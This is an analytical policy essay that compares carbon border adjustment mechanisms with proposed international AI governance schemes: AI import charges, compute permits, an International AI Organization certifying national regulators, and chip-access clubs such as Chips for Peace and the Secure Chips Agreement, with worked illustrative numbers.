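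The pressure on governments is limited because the charge applies only to what a country sells to the EU. *Why carbon border adjustment mechanisms will not save the planet* (Tarr, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 Russia exported 0.1 per cent of its cement output to the EU, and 21 per cent of its output of some non-ferrous metals. A Russian carbon price on all cement would burden the whole industry to avoid the charge on that 0.1 per cent. A government that wants just the revenue can tax only its exports to the EU, much as Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag propose for the United States. Tarr and colleagues do think that a border charge makes carbon pricing easier to accept in the country that imposes it, because local industry no longer fears being undercut at home.

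The Commission's review also cites an early study of Indian steel. Firms with emissions near or below the EU average kept their sales volumes steady and raised prices by 2 to 3 per cent, while high-emission firms' prices fell by around 9 per cent. So the mechanism seems to have affected exporters before anyone had to pay, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that it has affected governments.

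### An AI charge, with numbers

To copy CBAM, a strict country would charge foreign developers for the safety costs they avoided. The developer in the earlier example avoided $200 million in costs and an eight-month delay by training its model in the lax country. The table itemizes the $200 million and puts a dollar value on the delay. The charge is hypothetical and the figures are invented.

| Cost avoided | Amount |
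|---|---|
| Safety testing | $150 million |
| Independent audit | $50 million |
| Eight months' delay, at $50 million of lost profit a month | $400 million |
| Total | $600 million |

Suppose the model will earn $10 billion worldwide, including $2 billion in the strict country. The avoided cost of $600 million is 6 per cent of worldwide revenue. A 6 per cent charge on sales in the strict country would therefore put the foreign developer level there with a domestic rival that has the same worldwide sales and followed the rules. But the charge would collect only $120 million, leaving the foreign developer $480 million better off than if it had followed the rules, so it would train in the lax country again.

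The strict country could try to recover the full $600 million from its own market with a 30 per cent charge, but the developer might then stop selling there. If five countries did the same, the developer would pay for the avoided tests five times.

A charge per tonne of steel matches the carbon cost because each tonne causes its own emissions. An AI developer pays for testing a model once, however many customers it has, and another copy costs almost nothing. The testing cost per sale therefore depends on total sales, which nobody knows when the model comes out. If testing cost $600 million, the right rate would be 3 per cent on sales of $20 billion, but 30 per cent on sales of $2 billion. The regulator would have to guess the rate or keep correcting it. If the developer let anyone download the model for free, there would be no sales to charge.

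A government would also have to collect the money without help from customs. Officers can stop a shipment of steel, but a customer of a foreign AI service gets answers directly from a server abroad. This problem is manageable, since governments already make foreign firms register and pay sales tax on digital services. The December deal similarly makes sellers, rather than consumers, responsible for CBAM on goods sold to the EU at a distance from July 2028. Charging for a model inside another product is harder. The EU could draw up a list of 417 goods that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, but any software firm in a third country can build a foreign model into its accounting or medical software, so a list of such products would never be complete.

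The charge would also fall on the wrong firms. A steel mill that sells half as much emits roughly half as much, but an AI model with ten customers can do as much harm as one with ten million if one of the ten uses it to attack a power grid.

The basis for an AI charge would also be harder to measure. An inspector can find out how much coal a mill burned, but the $600 million is what a developer would have lost under rules that never applied to it, and two-thirds of it is profit that would have gone to competitors. The Commission had trouble setting benchmarks even for carbon, which is a physical quantity. Its original benchmark would have let steel made from iron reduced with natural gas enter free for the first years, while importers of steel made from recycled scrap, which causes fewer emissions, would have been charged. The Commission had to create a separate benchmark to correct this.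 Clausing and Wolfram think that border adjustments make most sense alongside a carbon price and are hard to design without one as a guide. They do suggest a pilot for methane in which exporters of oil and gas would either adopt equivalent regulations or pay a fee. An AI charge would need a design closer to this pilot, but regulators can at least measure methane leaks.

Even under a perfectly calculated charge, a developer that paid $120 million could still sell an untested model, which the safety rule is meant to prevent. Stricter testing elsewhere cannot make up for that sale in the way that emission cuts elsewhere can make up for carbon emissions. The strict country could raise the charge until no developer would pay it, but the charge would then work as a ban, and there would be no reason to calculate it.

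A charge would not put much pressure on the lax country's government either. With its own carbon price, India can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. A safety requirement raises no revenue for the government, and in the example the developer would have to spend $600 million to avoid a $120 million charge. The two amounts would be equal only if every country where the developer sells imposed the charge.

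### Permits for compute

Compute, the hardware used to train and run models, may be AI's closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph argues that regulators should start with compute because cloud companies already meter it by the hour. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute for such runs in a given period, and require developers to hold tradable permits for what they use. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and the regulator would use their findings to set a multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits that developer needs.

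If a permit costs $1 million and two developers each plan a run of 100 units, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 needs 80 permits, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150. The second developer would save $70 million on permits by matching the first's multiplier, so it would come out ahead if the necessary safety work cost less than that. Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and escalating penalties. He would spend part of the auction revenue on audit capacity in countries that lack it, and coalitions of countries could recognise each other's audits.

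Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm", that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance. He answers that bank regulators face similar trade-offs when they make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and that imperfect pricing is better than none. The comparison with banks is reasonable, but it exposes a weakness in his case for using compute. He prefers compute because judging what a model can do is subjective, yet his multiplier depends on that judgement. If evaluators underestimate a model's danger, its developer will pay too little.

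The proposal has no border measure, so by itself it would encourage developers to train in countries without permits. A country could add one by requiring foreign developers to surrender permits for the compute embedded in a model before selling it there. This would give the border charge a unit, but inspectors would need reliable records from data centres abroad. Developers can also use little compute to train a capable model on a stronger model's answers, so that most of the compute appears in another firm's records. Foreign developers could still gain entry by buying permits, unless the country refused models with the worst evaluation results.

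### What an AI rule could borrow

Some parts of CBAM would work without the charge. A strict country can replace the payment with a market-access condition, under which nobody may sell a frontier model there without evidence that it is safe. The regulator then does not need to estimate sales or avoided costs, and a developer cannot pay to skip the tests.

The deduction for a carbon price paid abroad has a useful equivalent too. CBAM credits what the producer actually paid, whatever its government's general record on climate. An AI regulator could likewise accept tests a developer had already completed under another country's rules and require only the missing ones. If a foreign agency had properly tested a model for help with cyberattacks but not with biological weapons, only the biological weapons test would remain. Careful developers in lax countries could then enter the market, which a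 club would not allow. But deciding whether a foreign test is as good as a domestic one is harder than subtracting €67 from €278, because it takes expert judgement and some trust in the people who ran the test. The Commission was slow even with the carbon deduction, and left those rules until 2026, after it had settled most of the others.

The most useful feature to copy may be the default value. If a developer offers no evidence on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator can presume that it could and apply the restrictions for such models until the developer shows otherwise. The default has to be pessimistic because, if it were set at the average, developers with worse-than-average models would do better to provide no evidence. This is a good reason for CBAM's mark-up. Tarr and colleagues warn that default values, like any charge based on averages, also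 weaken the incentive to improve. A harsh enough presumption reduces that problem for any developer that wants access to the market. But a small firm with a harmless model may then have to pay for tests, so the scheme would need a threshold like CBAM's 50 tonnes, although a single dangerous model below it could do great harm.

Developers could respond with their own form of resource shuffling, selling a well-tested version of a model in the strict country and one with fewer safeguards everywhere else. Customers there would be safer, but the strict country's people would still face attacks from anyone abroad who used the other version.

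## Certifying countries: the proposed International AI Organization

A border charge on foreign models leaves the government of a lax country with little reason to change its rules. To put pressure on that government directly, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would inspect countries' AI regulation and certify those that meet a common standard. Certified countries would trade in AI products and components only with one another. The developer in the running example, which trained its model in the lax country, could then not sell it in the strict one, even if it had tested the model carefully.

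*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) used almost the same name for a treaty organisation that would begin as a forum for debate and might later make binding rules. The 2023 plan needs no treaty, and Harack (2024) counts this among its advantages in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. Each member's own trade law would make the certificate matter.

### What a country would have to do

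The IAIO would look at a country's laws and at its regulator's ability to enforce them. It would set a minimum and let countries choose how to reach it. Trager and colleagues sketch a standard that would require each country to introduce three kinds of licence.

| Licence for | Suggested threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ computing operations in training | The developer informs the regulator before training, and the developer or a third party assesses the risks |
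| An AI firm | Training above a set amount of compute | The firm proves that its systems are secure and that it has followed earlier rules |
| A data centre | More than 1,000 specialised chips | The operator turns away unlicensed firms and projects and reports frontier training runs |

The data-centre licence deals most directly with leakage. The Shanghai firm INF Tech used Nvidia chips in Indonesia, which shows that a ban on chip exports does not stop a firm from renting chips abroad. If Indonesia were certified, its data centres would have to refuse any customer without a licence, and Indonesia would risk losing its certificate if they did not.

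National regulators, rather than the International AI Organization (IAIO), would deal with developers, though a country too poor to build its own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms. Inspectors who examine a frontier model may learn how the developer built it, and Trager and colleagues mention suspicions that some states used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to gather technical secrets.

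The IAIO would still need some of those secrets to set good standards. If a firm found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, a run just below the threshold of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that used to need 10²⁵. The firm's government would be reluctant to explain the method to foreign officials. It could recommend a lower threshold without saying why, much as governments pass intelligence to the IAEA without revealing their sources. Trager and colleagues accept that such a recommendation would persuade fewer people.

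The scheme excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive purposes. Trager and colleagues argue that private firms lead the field and that arms control is slow and often fails, so governments should not wait for it before regulating civilian AI. They also hope that experience with civilian rules will help governments control military systems later. But the exclusion would let a state avoid licensing by turning its leading developer's next training run into a defence project, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

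### The two bans

Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. An uncertified country's developers would lose their customers in member states, and manufacturers in that country that used their models might too. Members would also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Certification might not guarantee access to these exports, because governments also restrict chips for other reasons. Members could agree not to undercut one another, as existing export-control groups do, so that a country refused by one supplier could not turn to another.

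The bans would make up most of *P*, the loss from staying outside. *P* is again smallest for a country with its own chips and a large home market. Trager and colleagues argue in an appendix that world trade rules would probably allow the bans.

### Why members would enforce them

A trade ban also costs the country that imposes it. As an invented example, suppose that 20 equal-sized countries each gain $1 billion a year from AI trade with each of the others, and that 19 of them have certificates. The table compares what one member earns from AI trade if it enforces the ban on the uncertified country with what it earns if it alone ignores the ban. The names of the two versions are Harack's.

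| Version of the scheme | Member enforces the ban | Member ignores the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: each member decides whether to impose bans | $18 billion | $19 billion |
| Strong: a member must impose bans to keep its certificate | $18 billion | $1 billion |

In the basic version, each member would rather leave the punishing to the others, and if they all do, nobody punishes. In the strong version, a member that ignored the trade ban would lose its own certificate, and the other 18 would have to stop trading with it, leaving it only its trade with the outsider. Any of the 18 that kept trading with it would face the same penalty, so each has reason to enforce that ban too.

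A single member can therefore no longer escape the cost of enforcement by itself. All the members would have to agree to change the rule to get the full $19 billion. Trager and colleagues describe this as reversing the usual collective-action problem, since countries would now need to act together to *avoid* enforcing.

The strong version depends on detecting secret trade. A member that traded secretly with the outsider would gain $1 billion if nobody found out and lose $17 billion if the IAIO did, so cheating would pay on average if the chance of detection were below one in 18. The strong version is also harder to start, because each government must write the bans into law before it gets a certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest allowing some lead time, and add that politicians could at least present the stricter agreement to voters as a serious attempt to solve the problem.

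They also warn that the departure of a key state could lead others to leave. In the example, if nine of the 19 members left, each remaining member would have nine trading partners inside the scheme and ten outside it, so it would do better to leave too. A single member whose market was as big as those of nine ordinary members combined could start this by leaving.

### What aviation, shipping and banking already do

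Trager and colleagues base their plan on three bodies that assess governments and leave any punishment to other governments. Two are UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which audit how states oversee airlines and shipping. The third is the Financial Action Task Force, which grades controls on money laundering, and they copy its checks on whether a country's rules work in practice. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the same three as examples of organisations that monitor governments and sometimes check how well they enforce their own rules.

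The IMO cannot punish anyone, but ports in other countries may turn away or detain ships from a state that breaks IMO standards. Ships from a compliant state can also face inspections and delays after visiting a non-compliant state's ports. Some IMO rules already require states to write enforcement into their own laws, which Trager and colleagues cite as evidence that their strong version can work.

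ICAO's auditors examine a country's aviation authority, not its airlines. They use a standard set of questions about eight elements of oversight, including the law, the training of inspectors and the surveillance of airlines. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the auditors find its system satisfactory. If a country lets an airline operate below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk, the auditors record a "significant safety concern". ICAO then sends the technical details to all its member states, which each decide what to do.

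The United States also makes its own assessment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends a small team to a foreign regulator for about a week to check the same eight elements, and failing one is enough to put the country in Category 2, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*. The FAA then bars the country's airlines from starting new services to the United States and freezes their existing ones. US airlines may not sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight codes. If the faults persist, the FAA can recommend that the US government suspend or revoke the airlines' permission to operate in the United States, according to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*.

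Thailand went through both systems. After ICAO raised its concerns in early 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its website that June, and the FAA moved the country to Category 2 later in the year. The EU chose not to impose restrictions, according to 50SkyShades' *Thai airlines spared European ban*. No Thai airline was flying to the United States at the time, so the FAA's decision only stopped new routes.

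Thailand's regulator, CAAT, began recertifying the country's airlines with help from British, French, Japanese and EU experts. ICAO's inspectors returned in September 2017 and visited two of the recertified airlines, and ICAO removed the flag on 6 October, according to CAAT's statement *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017). The Bangkok Post's *Prayut* reported that the head of CAAT said Thai airlines would now have a chance to start new flights to China, Japan and South Korea, and that shares in Thai Airways rose by nearly 8 per cent before falling back a little. But the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025. Its reassessment, which began in November 2024, had found 36 more faults for CAAT to correct.

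Under the strong version of the IAIO, the EU would have had to stop the flights in 2015 or lose its own certificate. This makes the penalty more predictable, but one mistaken finding by the assessors would close every member's market to the assessed country, whereas in aviation a government that doubts ICAO's finding can keep allowing the flights.

The penalty can also hurt firms in the country that imposes it. The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 even though the US airline Delta owned 49 per cent of Aeromexico (Travel Weekly, *FAA downgrades Mexico civil aviation authority's safety rating*). Delta then had to take its code off Aeromexico's flights (AIN, *FAA Downgrades Mexico's Safety Rating to Category 2*, 2021). A US cloud company with data centres in a country that lost its AI certificate would be in a similar position, and would probably lobby against the ban.

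Trager and colleagues point out that there were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved over those years, and ICAO's audits began only in 1999, so the comparison is weak evidence that the audits work. Countries audited from 2022 to 2024 scored 68.67 per cent on average, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Among the eight elements of oversight, they scored lowest on resolving safety problems, at 57.14 per cent. States also persuaded ICAO to postpone ten audits or other checks. AI regulators would probably also struggle to resolve safety problems, since passing a licensing law is easier than stopping a national champion from breaking it.

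### One country's path through the scheme

The middle power in the earlier table would lose $6 billion a year by staying outside a club, and joining would cost it a net $5 billion. Suppose several large AI markets and chip producers establish the IAIO, agree on the three licences and give other countries two years before the bans begin. The middle power passes a licensing law, sets up a regulator and writes both bans into its trade law. Assessors check the law, then check the regulator's files to see whether it has inspected any training runs or refused any licences, and the IAIO certifies the country.

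Three years later, the regulator learns that a leading national developer has trained a model without a licence, and does nothing. The assessors find out from a data centre's records. Trager and colleagues do not set out a procedure for withdrawing a certificate, but one modelled on aviation might give the government a few months to act. If the government still protects the developer, the country loses its certificate and every other member must apply both bans. The country's AI firms immediately lose their customers in member states. The chip ban takes longer to have an effect because the country's existing chips keep working.

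The $6 billion loss would exceed the $5 billion saving, so the government fines the developer, has the model tested and invites the assessors back. Like ICAO's inspectors in Thailand, they confirm that the regulator now acts on violations, and the IAIO restores the certificate. All the members would then reopen their markets together, unless some ran their own assessments. Trager and colleagues would allow separate assessments, partly for states that do not want to share technical knowledge with the IAIO. A country facing separate assessments could wait years for a second approval, as Thailand did.

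The plan also leaves open what would happen to models trained before the country lost its certificate. Foreign firms may have built them into their own products, and a sudden ban would punish those firms for the government's failure. The IAIO could copy the freeze that the FAA uses in Category 2, so that existing models stayed on sale but new ones could not enter.

### Finding uncertified AI in a car or a contract

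Airport officials know which government oversees each airline that lands there, but a customs officer looking at an imported car cannot tell whether its engineers designed the brakes with a model trained in an uncertified country. A lawyer who drafts a contract with such a model may email it to the client, so it never passes through customs.

How much this matters depends on the scope of the ban. Trager and colleagues at one point would require that any AI used to develop a product come from a certified country, which would cover both the brakes and the contract. Elsewhere they limit the rule to "relevant AI products", which could mean models, AI services, and goods that contain a model, such as a car with driver-assistance software.

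They suggest two ways of tracing AI. One is a chain of custody like the one the Forest Stewardship Council uses for wood, in which certified firms trade only with one another and keep records. The other is technical marking, which can show who made a digital file and whether anyone has changed it. They admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the methods need more work.

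Neither would help much with the brakes. A table contains the wood that left the forest, but a finished brake design contains no part of the model that helped produce it. A manufacturer with something to hide would remove any mark on the design file, which is easy to do. The maritime rules about earlier port visits are the closest parallel, but they work because ports record the ships that call there. Few companies could list every model their engineers and their suppliers' engineers have consulted.

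The narrower ban is more practical. Importers could declare which models their products contain and which services those products use, and regulators could inspect the software and fine importers for false declarations. Firms in uncertified countries could still use unlicensed models to design ordinary goods more cheaply, which would give them some advantage over competitors in member states. But members would lose little safety, because a car must pass the usual brake tests whoever designed it, and the worst dangers of a frontier model come from the model itself.

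Even the narrow ban would miss models that anyone can download for free. A developer in an uncertified country could publish one, and a firm in a member state could run it on its own machines without importing anything customs would see. The regulator would have to find the model after it was in use.

### Who would certify the United States

Under the plan, the founders would set up the IAIO, which would then certify them against standards they had agreed on through it. Trager and colleagues want the board to include countries with and without frontier developers, along with technical experts and civil society. They consider reserving seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, because those countries might otherwise not join. They also acknowledge that the great powers agree less about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear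 weapons.

A balanced board could make the assessments fairer, but it would not solve the problem of punishing a founder. Trager and colleagues discuss a key state leaving, but not what would follow if the IAIO refused to certify one. In the example with 20 countries, expelling a member as large as nine ordinary ones would have the same effect as its departure. The others would do better to leave too, and if they foresaw this, they would not expel it.

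The United States may be such a member. In the 2022 figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce, it received 54 per cent of private AI investment across the 15 countries listed. Investment is only a rough guide to trade, and the figures are old, but the US position in chips and models supports the same conclusion. The United States would also fail the suggested standard today because it has no federal licensing law for frontier models. The IAIO would have to relax the standard or start without its most important member.

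ICAO does audit the United States. Its audit of the FAA found no significant safety concern, at a time when the agency was being criticized for its oversight of the aircraft maker Boeing, according to The Air Current, a trade publication. But a bad result would not have obliged any country to close its airports to US airlines. The IAIO's bans would be automatic, which makes the organization effective against smaller states but also makes an honest verdict on the United States riskier.

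### Could a small start grow?

Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think the scheme could begin with "just a few major players" and that their trade bans would draw in others. Aviation offers some support. The United States began assessing other countries on its own in August 1992, as the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program* records. ICAO launched its audit programme in January 1999, according to ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*, and by the start of 2025 it had audited 187 of its 193 member states. But the United States was enforcing standards that ICAO's members had already accepted. The IAIO's founders would have to write the standards and persuade other countries to accept them at the same time.

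A small club with strong enforcement also has trouble attracting members, because they must ban AI trade with every country outside it. Suppose again that there are 20 equal countries, and that *n* of them are in the club. A country that stays out can trade with the other 19 − *n* outsiders, while a country that joins can trade only with the *n* existing members. Leaving aside the costs and benefits of the safety rules, a country gains from joining only when *n* is greater than 19 − *n*, so the club needs at least ten members before others have a reason to join. Five founders would each go from 19 trading partners to four, and no outsider would have a commercial reason to join them.

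So a few major players could be enough if together they accounted for about half of AI trade or controlled something outsiders could not buy elsewhere, such as the most advanced chips. A smaller group could adopt the licences first and start the bans only when countries with half of the trade had joined, just as many treaties take effect only after enough states have ratified them. The lead time that Trager and colleagues suggest would allow this, but until the bans began, the founders would bear the cost of the rules with no way to press others to share it.

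### What exists since 2023

No government has set up the IAIO. Trager and colleagues wanted leaders to use the first global summit on AI safety to plan it, and to agree on its structure within six months. The summit took place at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and produced a joint declaration on AI risks, but no such plan. Several governments have since created AI safety institutes, which test models and share methods with one another. These institutes could supply some of the expertise the IAIO would need, but none of them licenses developers, certifies other countries or can close a market.

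Other researchers have since raised the same difficulties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from international security agreements, leaves for future work how to verify compliance, respond to violations and balance the leading AI nations against the rest of the world. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that separate or overlapping international forums, as well as distrust between the United States and China, could make a common standard harder to reach. A certification body would be especially vulnerable to such a split, because two rival groups could each certify their own members and ban trade with the other.

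## Chips in exchange for safety rules: Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

Two proposals from 2024 would build a club on access to advanced AI chips instead of the IAIO's broad trade bans. Only countries that regulate frontier AI could buy the chips.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found such a club. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on spreading the benefits of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

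Members would regulate frontier models at home and test each one for specific dangerous capabilities before release. The agreement would not cover models without such capabilities, so each country could decide how to treat them. Members would also share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members. O'Keefe suggests subsidised access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash, and wants the recipients to have a large say in which of these they get.

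Finally, members would stop non-members from undermining the other two commitments, mainly by refusing to export chips to them. The ban could extend to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models. Weights are the numbers a developer gets by training a model, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

Sharing benefits helps meet the participation condition. The middle power in the earlier example stays out when an important chip producer keeps selling to outsiders, because joining then costs it $2 billion a year more than exclusion. Shared benefits worth more than that would make joining worthwhile again.

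A country that received chips and model weights could leave the club and keep both. Cash and access to models on another member's servers would stop when the country left, but they make the recipient dependent on the donor. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) warns that countries that control frontier AI could exploit such dependence by cutting off service or imposing worse terms of trade. It proposes that middle-sized economies pool their computing, data and researchers instead. But a pooled project would still have to buy its chips from the same suppliers, so a chip club could put pressure on it too.

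Donor countries may also hesitate. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* describes the risk that countries receiving the best US technology might contribute nothing or even use it against America. The reason it gives for sharing anyway is that China might otherwise make the offer first.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids members to export nuclear material to states that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards. Members of his Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country without a certified safety regime. An International AI Agency, with much the same role as the IAIO, would certify these regimes.

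Belfield sketches a regime that becomes stricter over time. At first, developers would only notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, they would submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. They would also have to protect their models from theft. Data centres would report how customers use their machines, and regulators could block the release of a model that failed its tests. A government could also apply the chip rule to its own companies, so that a developer that refused oversight could not assemble a large chip cluster.

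The agreement would cover few products. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

The Secure Chips Agreement would be introduced in four phases. Members would first set up a registry of advanced chips, and reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta might be enough to build it. They would then make each holder responsible for its chips and carry out random audits. Next they would require security features in the chips themselves. They would deny chips to countries outside the system only in the last phase, so until then a country with weak safety rules would face no penalty for them.

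| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Members negotiate it and a central organisation publishes it | The International AI Agency |
| Who checks a country | The organisation's experts, other members, and the intelligence services of powerful members | The agency |
| What a country must do | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, help to deny chips to outsiders | Meet the agency's standard for frontier AI and track its advanced chips |
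| What an outsider loses | Advanced chips, and possibly cloud computing and model weights | Large imports of advanced chips |
| How a country returns | O'Keefe gives no procedure | Members reassess the country once it complies |

A country cut off from chip sales under Belfield's scheme would know what to fix, whereas a member expelled under O'Keefe's would have to negotiate its return. Even under Belfield's scheme, the members would decide when to resume sales, and they might disagree. Neither proposal includes the IAIO's ban on importing AI from outside the club, so a developer outside the club with enough chips could keep selling its models to members.

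Belfield expects the governments of chip-producing countries to support the agreement because a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, would undercut their own rules. That argument holds only if they have such rules. The US executive order that required developers to report large training runs was in force when he wrote, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The US, the club's most important seller, would now have no such rules to protect.

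He also answers the objection that the scheme would antagonise China. He argues that US export controls already deny China advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least offer a way to regain them. But he thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies without China, and it is hard to see how China would earn a certificate from it. Gulf states that buy many chips but have no effective frontier regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could also resent the rule, as many countries resent the NPT's division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not.

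### Who makes the chips, and who has them

The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, US companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest circuits, and three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nuclear technology has more suppliers. According to Belfield, each type of equipment that the main nuclear export-control group covers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

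Computing power is just as concentrated. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the United States controlled about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They count about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. These counts add up to far less than the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so the shares appear to come from a sample of large clusters.

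*Geopolitics of AI*, a newer study by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate where AI compute has ended up since 2022. It puts 72 per cent in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

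On these figures, a chip club has strong leverage over the countries that share the remaining 18 per cent, most of which cannot make such chips. It has almost none over the United States, which has most of the chips and sells them to everyone else.

### How the leverage wears away

Chinese production is the smallest threat to the club's leverage for now. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This gap depends on export controls that the United States and its allies might relax, and strict controls also encourage China to build its own industry. O'Keefe concedes that his scheme would be "seriously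 weakened" if China built that industry and stayed outside the club.

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records support the idea that many came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small. It is still only about 4 per cent of the world total, but a club that mainly wanted to influence China would have lost a good part of its leverage.

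A company can also rent chips abroad, as Alibaba and ByteDance do in Southeast Asia. This may be easier to stop than smuggling, because a data centre's owner can close a customer's account, but nobody can recall a smuggled chip. Five US companies hold so much of the world's compute that US law could reach a large part of the rental market. But a customer may divide its work between providers to hide it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have been hidden as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Providers would have to share their records to detect this.

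Training a given model also takes less computation over time, which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, see as a key difficulty for any fixed limit on compute. If, for illustration, better methods halved the computation needed each year, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, which many more countries could afford. A developer can also improve an existing model with less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it.

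Some countries do not need to train their own models, because anyone can download the weights of many good ones. These open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that countries without advanced chips can run smaller versions on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs. They would still need good chips to run the largest models for many users at a reasonable cost. For a country that only uses AI, exclusion from the club would therefore mean a delay of some months and higher running costs. If adopting the rules would burden it more than that, it will stay outside.

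Members could forbid their own developers to publish the weights of dangerous models, and O'Keefe proposes controlling the export of those weights. Neither measure would remove weights already published or bind developers outside member countries. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite US chip restrictions, and claimed that it rivalled leading closed models at a much lower cost. Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smuggled chips, foreign clouds and software that nobody monitors.

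### Can outsiders undo a compute agreement?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists ways in which countries outside an agreement could undermine it. An outside country might train a dangerous model itself, hire researchers who left member countries, host secret projects for a member, or find more efficient training methods. Its companies could also undercut competitors that pay for safety, and those that lost business would lobby their governments to leave the agreement or never join. Members would have to monitor every outside country, which would be most expensive at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the cost.

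The team replies that members should offer joiners access to their computing clusters and refuse to import AI services from countries that stay out. This would remove much of the price advantage, and it fills the gap in O'Keefe's and Belfield's proposals. Members would also forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere. If an outsider still came close to superintelligence, members would move from sanctions to cyber operations and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware. A country that left would first have to help neutralise its own clusters over 12 months, which might address O'Keefe's worry about members leaving with shared assets.

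Those replies suit an agreement that both the United States and China have joined, as the team proposes. Without China, the ban on AI services would push buyers towards Chinese models, and an attack on a Chinese data centre could start a war. The team also has a much more drastic aim than O'Keefe or Belfield. Governments that would consider sabotage to prevent human extinction would be very unlikely to consider it to enforce a licensing rule.

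The team also expects outsiders to weaken over time, because chips wear out and become obsolete. Belfield similarly argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips when each generation is out of date within a few years. This could stop an outsider from catching up with the newest models without stopping it from building the ones that members worry about now. If an outsider loses a tenth of its chips every year and cannot replace them, it has 59 per cent of them after five years. But if the computation needed for a given model still halves yearly, those chips can train today's most dangerous model 19 times as fast as the whole stock could at the start. World compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If members kept up that rate, an outsider that had started level with them would have about one 660th of their compute after five years.

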